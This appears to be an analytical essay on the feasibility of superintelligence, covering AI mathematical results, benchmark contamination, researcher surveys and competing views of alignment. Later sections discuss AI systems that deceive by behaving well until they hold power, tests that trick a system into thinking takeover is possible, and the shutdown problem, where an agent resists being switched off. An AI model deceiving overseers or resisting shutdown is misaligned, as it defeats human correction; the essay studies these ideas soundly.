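The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can always undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Verifying it only requires computing the determinant and finding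 two points that the map sends to the same place, since no map can undo that.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The solution reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a precise claim about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros affect how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

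Both problems were among seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. According to a November 2026 Yam News report on all seven, P versus NP, part of the Yang–Mills problem, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture were still open, though OpenAI had published partial results on the last two.

These results are hardest to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will be unable to handle sequences of text that are absent from their training data. No training data contained a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because nobody had found one. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics, like chess, is a logic system, and so doesn't show how machines will handle complex systems. That would preserve their impossibility thesis, which is about open-ended environments, but their prediction would then need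 an exception for mathematics, which is one of the most demanding things people do.

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems would be "decoys" that fail rigorous tests of human-like behavior. Checking a proof is a rigorous test, but not of human-like behavior, since a system could prove theorems in a way that no person would. Their prediction may still be true, but it matters less to whether superintelligence is feasible if a system that fails those tests can still prove the Riemann hypothesis.

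Programs have done remarkably well on open problems in mathematics. We might have expected them to fall behind if human mathematicians could see truths that no program can reach, as the Lucas-Penrose argument claims. Their success doesn't refute the argument, which never identified an ordinary open problem that a program couldn't solve.

### Whether proving theorems shows an ability to form concepts

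Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, accepts that many of the AI results are correct but denies that they show an ability to invent new concepts. He illustrates the difference with two nineteenth-century mathematicians. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. People have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory became fundamental throughout mathematics.

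Klainerman thinks famous open problems suit AI because people have already formulated the question and developed the relevant concepts. He considers the Navier–Stokes solution technically impressive but thinks we learn little about real fluids from it, since the flows it constructs are highly unphysical and probably unstable. He would have learned more from a proof that flows break down in this way only in exceptional cases, which neither people nor AI can yet provide.

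Klainerman seems right that solving a problem is weak evidence that a system can create new concepts. The Jacobian counterexample is a set of formulas, and someone could find one without inventing a theory. But he also asks what numerical objective could ever lead a machine to calculus, or from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. That question is just as hard to answer about people. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, which has no obvious connection to calculus, yet humans discovered calculus anyway. So a process can produce abilities that its objective doesn't describe.

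Klainerman also argues that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to a new idea. This gap in the data is real, but it matters less for systems that also learn by trial and error, since they produce their own attempts and find out which ones succeed. Other mathematicians are more impressed. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible.

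### Paid projects and office work

Most work is less clearly defined than a proof. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

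This rise makes it hard to argue that varied commercial work is beyond the reach of current methods, but Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on almost three projects in five. Even a perfect score wouldn't show superintelligence, because a project counts as a success if the result is only as good as the professional's.

Epoch AI published a more discouraging study the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The best result was on a data center analysis, which two Claude models did at the level of a contractor.

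A model can average 82% and still fail every task. A research report can get nine things in ten right and still be unusable if the tenth is its main conclusion. Epoch AI found this sort of weakness on research tasks, where the models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan in which AI systems judge their own improvements.

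The two studies are consistent, because a freelancer's client has usually decided what to make before the project starts, while a researcher has to work out what matters. Müller and Cannon's foot soldier and general differ in much the same way. But Epoch AI alone chose the tasks, set the standard and did the grading, so its study is more useful for finding the models' weaknesses than for estimating how much human work they could do.

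### Whether benchmark scores can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith think that high scores on standard tests come largely from contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions or their answers. One of their main examples is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from real software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Developers usually reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, and the best systems scored nearly 80%.

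In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the company had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected working solutions. The auditors also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions without searching for them.

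Memorized solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject working solutions lower it. The auditors had also picked problems that gave the model trouble, so the share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower than 59.4%. The audit is a good reason to stop using SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't show whether the models were worse than their scores suggested.

Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test whose makers used private commercial code to limit contamination. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are deliberately longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so contamination explains only some of the gap.

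Other kinds of tests have this problem too. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and some commercial models guessed what it was, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

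Landgrebe and Smith conclude only that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines. That seems fair for benchmarks, but it leaves out the evidence that contamination can't explain.

New theorems are the clearest case, because a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written. It may well have learned all the proof's techniques from its training data, but human mathematicians also learn most of their techniques from other people. Paid projects are a less certain case. They have no simple answer key to memorize, but developers could train their models on similar projects, and they can optimize for any published index.

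In Epoch AI's study, two models that tie on benchmarks were 17 points apart on real tasks, so benchmark scores evidently leave out something that matters at work. This gives Landgrebe and Smith some support.

### Whether more reasoning keeps helping

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as proving theorems, writing code and playing chess. He argues that more power brings diminishing returns in open-ended settings, because people, markets and societies are inherently unpredictable and reasoning can't supply information that nobody has. For example, no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, since that depends on people's feelings and circumstances from moment to moment. Heylighen also thinks AI has already absorbed most of what people have written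 down. People built up that knowledge over millennia by observing and testing the world, and he expects further gains to require the same kind of observation and testing.

Unpredictability affects people too, but it could still rule out superintelligence in some fields. Suppose that hidden causes prevent anyone from predicting a certain kind of event correctly more than 70% of the time, and the best human forecasters already manage 68%. Even a perfect reasoner would do only slightly better. If many fields were like this, no machine could greatly exceed people in virtually every field.

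So far the evidence for this is mixed. Heylighen cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. Epoch AI's results are consistent with this. But unpredictability doesn't explain why people did better, because they face it too. A model that overlooks the key finding in a set of results has the information it needs but lacks judgment, and Heylighen's argument doesn't show that judgment can't improve far beyond the human level.

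The Remote Labor Index fits his view less well. Freelance projects are much less structured than theorems, yet the best success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. This doesn't refute him, because newer agents differ from older ones in many ways and extra reasoning may not have caused the improvement. A better test would use one model and vary how long it worked on well-structured and open-ended tasks. His argument is also most convincing for forecasting, and freelance work involves little of it. But the results do show that agents had a lot of room to improve at open-ended work in 2025.

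Heylighen is probably right that AI systems need contact with the world to learn much that is new. But his conclusion that no independent AI system could get enough contact, however great its computing power, seems too strong, because developers can connect AI systems to laboratories and sensors. Slow experiments would slow such systems' learning, but wouldn't necessarily limit how much they could learn.

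### Current systems and the strict definition

On a few mathematical problems, current systems may not be far from meeting Genewein and colleagues' strict standard for ASI, which is to outdo tens of thousands of experts. A model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open for eighty years. However, nobody had assigned tens of thousands of experts to it, so we don't know that they would have failed. The definition also requires reliability, which a list of solved problems can't show because it leaves out failed attempts.

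On most other kinds of problem, current systems are far below the standard, since Epoch AI's six models couldn't match even one employee. They also fail Bostrom's looser test. It's harder to say how close they are to AGI, because the median human would also fail Epoch AI's tasks and most of the freelance projects.

Today's systems are much broader than AlphaGo. An earlier version of Fable found the Jacobian counterexample, and the current version completes two in five freelance projects to a professional standard. The same methods can therefore produce exceptional results in one field and useful, though much lower, ability in many others.

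### What AI researchers expect

The newest survey of AI researchers is more about policy than feasibility. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of those questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. A researcher might favor this because superintelligence seems close, or because of dangers that don't require it, so we can't treat the answer as a forecast.

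*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still relies on a 2023 survey by AI Impacts as the most recent large survey of forecasts. The 2,778 researchers who answered it had seen none of the results described above, so their dates are mainly of historical interest, but the effect of the wording on their answers is still informative. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It was 2116 for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

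Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment, but the definition requires only that such machines could be built. Perhaps people think of short exercises when they read "task" and of everything a doctor or a judge does when they read "occupation". Quoting only one of the dates gives a misleading picture of what researchers expected.

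The survey's low response rate may also have biased its results. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear AI will wipe out humanity. If other skeptics declined for the same reason, the results underrepresent them.

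*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much the choice of respondents could matter. Kestin and Soares adapted a question from the 2023 survey, about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and asked it at a public talk by Soares at Harvard. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Other differences may explain part of the gap, since the Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and it came more than two years later. But people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are likely to be worried already. After about an hour of talk and discussion, the audience's median rose to between 60% and 80%.

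A University College London survey came closer to asking directly about feasibility. It covered over 4,000 researchers, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of them agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. The word "inevitably" makes this result hard to interpret, because someone who thinks AGI is possible but that people might decide not to build it should disagree.

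People who enjoy forecasting AI tend to expect superintelligence sooner than others do. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecaster from the previous year's exercise expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. As a group, these forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025 but underestimated revenue growth. That is a good record, but it covers only one year, and nobody can yet check their forecast for 2030.

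### How much weight expert opinion can bear

A researcher who gives even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 must also think it at least 50% likely to be feasible in practice, so these forecasts support feasibility to some extent. But the survey covered only machines that are better than human workers, and superintelligence has to be far better.

Researchers' opinions are most useful on matters they have experience of. They know which methods have failed and which obstacles were overcome, so if most of them can't name an obstacle that looks permanent, that is some evidence that there isn't one. They have no special authority on whether physics or the theory of computation sets a limit, unless they have studied the question. A valid proof that superintelligence is impossible would outweigh any number of researchers' predictions to the contrary.

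Their recent forecasts have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel of experts' forecasts of AI scores on a set of hard programming problems that its makers keep updating. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of the problems. Kestin and Soares also note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

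These errors suggest that experts are much better at judging what AI can do now than what it will do in ten years. They don't show that superintelligence will also come early, since Good and others made the opposite mistake. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, presumably because researchers had seen a year of impressive new systems. If their forecasts mostly follow the latest results, the surveys may add little evidence for anyone who has already taken account of the theorems and the paid projects.

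## The case for studying the systems in use

Many alignment researchers can do their work without knowing whether superintelligence is feasible. They think the AI systems people already use often work against someone's interests, and that this would deserve study even if AI never improved. Some see alignment as a general problem of handing tasks to machines. Others expect AI to become far more capable but think people can keep it under control by fairly ordinary means.

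### Alignment as a problem of delegation

LaCroix (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a philosophy textbook, borrows his definition from economics. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one person, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who may not do it as the principal would wish. In LaCroix's "structural definition", the agent is an AI system. An alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to such a system, and it can arise in three ways:

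- The system's objective is a poor substitute for what the person really wants.
- The person lacks information about how the system works or what it is doing.
- Several people have a stake in the task, and they want different things or know different amounts.

The definition doesn't mention how capable the system is. A simple formula for ranking job applicants could be misaligned in all three ways.

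LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, contrasts AI with a human agent. In the idealized economic model, a principal and an agent with conflicting goals can still cooperate if they have the same information, because the principal can write a contract that makes it worthwhile for the agent to do what she wants. With AI, a badly specified objective alone is enough to cause trouble because, LaCroix says, an AI system has no values except the objectives people program into it.

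That is questionable for systems that learn. Training can produce a system that pursues a different objective from the one its developers trained it on, which researchers call inner misalignment. LaCroix classes this as an information problem. But information would only help the developers notice the fault, and they would still have to find a way to correct it.

### One policing system, three kinds of misalignment

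LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, in which a police department uses software to predict where crime will occur. The department wants to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crimes, so developers train the software on past arrests, which depend heavily on where the police were looking.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime and each patrol makes five arrests a month. The police department happens to start with six patrols in the north and four in the south. Every month it moves one patrol to the district with more arrests.

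| Month | Patrols, north | Patrols, south | Arrests, north | Arrests, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

By the fifth month, the south appears from the arrest records to have no crime. A more cautious department might assign patrols in proportion to arrests, but it would keep the six-to-four split forever and could not learn from its data that the districts are alike.

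Suppose the developers fix the objective by using victims' reports instead of arrests. The department may still be unable to tell whether the software works. If the software predicts a burglary and a patrol goes to the location but nothing happens, the patrol may have deterred a burglar, or there may never have been one. The department also had to buy the software before knowing how well it would suit the city, and can't see which patterns the predictions depend on. Residents usually know even less and have no way to challenge the results.

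Finally, suppose the software is accurate and everybody understands it. The police chief may care mostly about the burglary rate, while residents also want to walk to work without an officer stopping them. Software that serves the chief well could serve the residents badly. LaCroix thinks the most serious misalignment occurs when the people who make, run or profit from a system are not the people it affects.

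Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Consulting more residents makes it harder to agree on an objective, and a more refined objective may need a model that fewer people can understand.

### What the definition implies for research

LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. He would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it. Regulators and liability law can influence which objectives companies choose, audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can give more people a say. LaCroix says that Gabriel's technical and normative problems both concern objectives, so solving them would still leave people with too little information and conflicts over who decides.

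He also argues that when people's aims are complex, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, because anyone who could measure the gap between the system's objective and the real goal could use that measurement to write a better objective. This seems too strong. In the policing example, a yearly survey of crime victims would show that the two districts are alike, even if it were too slow and expensive to use for training the software. LaCroix could reply that a survey measures only part of what people want, which is true, but a partial measurement can still expose a serious failure.

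LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more uses and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its task is narrow and well defined and few people have a direct stake in it. Superintelligence should then be especially hard to align, since it would be more general than any existing system. But this reasoning is mostly about breadth and doesn't cover whether a system could outwit the people overseeing it.

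LaCroix's book leaves superintelligence to an appendix, "Superintelligence and the Control Problem", according to its table of contents. The control problem is how people could keep a superintelligent system from acting against them. The book's main argument doesn't depend on solving this problem or on whether such a system will ever exist.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, take a similar approach to robots that keep learning after people put them to use. They argue that full alignment is impossible, partly because people disagree about values and change them over time. Designers should aim instead to make the remaining risk limited, justified and open to reassessment. A playground is a good comparison. Children will fall, so a sensible designer makes sure that they don't fall far or land on anything hard.

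This approach assumes that designers can limit the damage from each failure. They may be able to do that for a household robot, but it is much less clear that they could do it for a system able to harm millions of people at once.

### Nyrup's criticisms

In the review *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, Nyrup (2026) fully accepts the part of the definition about objectives. That part replaces vague talk of "values" with a concrete problem that can occur in both existing and future technology. He is less convinced by the other two parts.

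Nyrup thinks the analogy with human agents is strained when it comes to information. An employee usually knows more than the employer about how hard the employee is working. An AI system may have no information about its own behavior, or be unable to use it as a person would. Treating the system as an agent with private knowledge therefore risks making it seem more human than it is. The criticism is fair, but LaCroix could answer it with a small change to the definition. The police department doesn't understand the software, which is a problem whether or not the software "knows" anything.

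Nyrup's other objection is harder to answer. LaCroix includes environmental damage and exploited labor among the harms that alignment should cover. Nyrup imagines a child who never used the technology and dies in a mine that supplies minerals for computer chips. This is a grave injustice, but it is odd to call it a problem of delegation, since part of the injustice is that nobody gave her any say in what the technology was for. He suggests using "value alignment problem" only for problems with objectives, and treating these as one part of a broader class of problems that come from delegating tasks to AI.

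If Nyrup is right, alignment research on current systems is still worthwhile, but it addresses fewer present harms than LaCroix claims. A better-specified objective would not have made the mine safer. People who care most about such harms may do more to reduce them through labor law or environmental regulation than through any kind of alignment research.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a different argument for concentrating on current systems. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so and left people in charge.

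Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters for safety, and that people can limit how much of it an AI system gets. People can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor it, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and make its actions reversible. For example, a bank could let a very capable system draft payments without giving it any means of sending them.

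They also expect people to adopt AI slowly. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to learn to use those products, and organizations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis detection tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

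Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They don't think a company would give great power to a system that takes instructions too literally. If a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

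This is a good answer to the worry about overly literal machines, but not to the worry about deceptive ones, which would behave well in small tasks and badly once they had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help people detect it. They may be right, but experience with present systems can only partly support a prediction about future ones.

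They recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it without having to predict exactly what will go wrong. Most of the measures they propose, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. They admit that this isn't true of all of them. Releasing powerful models openly, for instance, prevents a few companies from controlling AI, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

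### Whether adoption is still slow

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that access to AI is not the same as use. People who think AI is spreading exceptionally fast often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of work hours.

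According to the guide, however, the use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI automated the choice of when to use reasoning in GPT-5. The rise came from the company changing a setting rather than from users changing their habits. Developers can evidently remove some obstacles to adoption very quickly, but not those that require an organization such as a hospital to restructure.

All these figures are also at least a year old. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, makes a broader objection. The reply suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, and treats better governance and progress on alignment as urgent. Wishful thinking may well explain some of the essay's popularity, but that doesn't show the essay is wrong.

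Slow adoption matters less for some risks than for others. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson gives a divided answer to whether AI is normal. He accepts the argument about jobs, since economic growth has been average and employment has risen even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable. But he thinks the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their response, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. They still prefer resilience to restrictions, which would gain little time because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

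AI research is another area where adoption may be fast. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for most of the speedup, then at least one company didn't need decades to reorganize its work. The argument that adoption will be slow would be weaker if the industry that adopts AI fastest were also the one that makes AI more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become somewhat more explicit about this. In the guide, they argued that outside limits on AI's power would hold even if AI improved itself, but they acknowledged in a footnote that self-improvement would make it more likely that their whole thesis was wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was describing the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity" in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), though he added that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. In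 August, the two published an essay on two case studies. According to *At a glance*, this early evidence indicates that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That supports Narayanan's confidence for now, but agents can speed up research considerably without being able to do all of it.

### The distraction argument

Nyrup reports that many people in AI ethics go further and think that research on superintelligence does harm by drawing attention away from existing problems.

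The argument starts with the people AI already affects. When a patient's sepsis goes undetected, investigators can find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. Time, money and political attention are limited, so devoting them to superintelligence leaves less for patients like this one. Claims about superintelligence are also very hard to refute. A believer can always say that the disaster is still to come, so the subject could absorb resources indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor add that estimates of extreme risk aren't based on comparable past events or precise models, and often differ by orders of magnitude.

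Precautions against superintelligence could make present harms worse. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful AI, those companies would face less competition and outsiders would find it harder to examine their systems. A flaw in one widely used model could then affect everything built on it.

Concern about extreme risks from AI may not displace concern about present ones. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in any case. Müller had feared otherwise in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where he complained that the press often wrote as if the only ethical issues were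 those that future technology would bring.

The experiments only tested reading headlines, though, which takes very little attention. They didn't test whether displacement happens when legislators have limited hours for hearings, or when researchers must choose which problem to spend three years on. Narayanan and Kapoor report that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year of a fierce dispute over a California AI safety bill. The dispute evidently didn't stop legislators from introducing other bills, but nobody knows how many they would have introduced without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety research focuses too heavily on what harmful things AI can do, and note how little anyone knows about how attackers actually use it.

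The complaint about untestable claims is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate speculative risk with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. If catastrophic misalignment is a risk of this kind, the sensible response is to investigate it, and Narayanan and Kapoor support more funding for research on risks. The asteroid was easier to investigate because astronomers knew exactly what to measure. The distraction argument is therefore a good reason to avoid projects whose conclusions no foreseeable evidence could change, but not to avoid the whole subject.

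### Who thinks superintelligence is impossible

None of these arguments requires superintelligence to be impossible. LaCroix's definition would apply to a superintelligent system as it does to policing software. LaCroix credits debates about superintelligence with clarifying important concepts, and objects only that they can obscure existing misalignment. Anyone persuaded by Landgrebe and Smith has an extra reason to study current systems, but someone who expects superintelligence could also choose to study them because they are the only ones available.

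Narayanan and Kapoor are the exception. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and in the guide they call it incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They regard tools as part of human intelligence, so they think the proper comparison is between AI and people using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than those people.

This conclusion depends on what the machine is compared with. Bostrom's definition compares it with human cognitive performance and doesn't require the humans to have an equally good machine to help them. A system could therefore be superintelligent in his sense even if people who used it did just as well. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. If most fields became like chess, AI would be superior even by their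 comparison. So the idea of superintelligence seems coherent, and their conclusion is a prediction that few fields will become like chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already near the limit of what is possible. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied that evolution never selected our ancestors for skill in forecasting contests, so it would be surprising if they had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that modern forecasters' skill comes much more from data, training and tools than from biology. Forecasting contests between AI systems and well-equipped teams of people could help settle the disagreement.

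Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop at the advanced AI they describe. They think planning for what comes afterwards is futile, just as planning for computers would have been at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their advice is reasonable if the next stage comes slowly enough for people to recognize it and respond.

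## The case that superintelligence needs research of its own

Waiting to respond until the next stage of AI arrives works only if people can still correct their mistakes then. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people won't be able to. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on aligning superintelligence long before ChatGPT, and Soares is its president.

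Their prediction rests partly on the claim that success in aligning current systems is poor evidence of success with a superintelligence. People can accept that claim without accepting the prediction.

### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest statement of the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. It goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers can safely test alignment methods only on AI systems that could not kill everyone or resist correction.
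2. A superintelligence could do both if it preferred to.
3. This difference could make a method that worked on the weaker systems fail on the superintelligence.
4. If the method fails then, nobody will get a chance to fix it.
5. So the method has to work the first time, in conditions where nobody could test it.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with a thought experiment in which you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. To test him, you could first make him the pretend dictator of your town. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so you can learn little from his good behavior about what he would do with an army.

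Researchers could test an AI system by trying to fool it into thinking it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only systems weak enough to fall for the trick. A superintelligence that had built its own weapon or escape route would understand it in enough detail to know it was real. Its mind might also have changed a great deal since the last safe test, especially if earlier AI systems had designed it.

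Engineers sometimes face a similar problem. Spacecraft designers can only approximate the conditions in the atmosphere of Mars until a craft enters it. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, which apparently crashed. Some missions do succeed the first time, because engineers have precise theories of what the craft will meet. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have no theories that precise.

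The argument shows that testing alone can't justify confidence, but not that an untested method will fail. To show that it will, Yudkowsky and Soares need further claims, which *IABIED Book Review* summarizes: human values are a tiny part of the range of possible goals, and current training methods are too imprecise to hit so small a target.

They also conclude that governments should stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. This is a separate claim, since someone could agree that superintelligence needs its own research and still expect researchers to finish in time, or could favor a halt for reasons unrelated to alignment. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a sympathetic review, complains that the book switches between "everyone dies if anyone builds it with today's techniques" and "everyone dies if anyone builds it". Better techniques, and so research, could change the outcome only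 if the claim is limited to today's techniques.

### The 2014 agenda

MIRI had set out to build the missing theory a decade earlier. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, proposed six topics:

- How can an agent learn about a world that it is part of? (AIXI, by contrast, stands outside its environment.)
- What makes one of an agent's possible actions the best?
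- How should an agent reason about logical facts that it has no time to work out?
- How can an agent reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself, such as a successor that it designs?
- How can designers make an agent that doesn't resist correction?
- How can an agent learn what people value, when nobody can write it down completely?

The question about actions is hard when, for example, an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed will defect, because that earns a dollar more whatever the copy does. But the copy runs the same program, so it defects too, and each gets $1 instead of $2. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal theory that would handle this case and cases where the other agent was only similar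 to the first or was good at predicting it.

Soares and Fallenstein's work on correction included the "shutdown problem". An agent that expects a score of 10 if it keeps working and 0 if someone switches it off has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If its designers raise the score for being off to 12, it has a reason to press the switch itself. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives, but then the agent has no reason to repair a broken switch. Soares and Fallenstein considered equal scores only a partial solution.

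They put theory first partly because no smarter-than-human system existed to experiment on, and partly because they thought tests without theory were unreliable. In one experiment they describe, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this.

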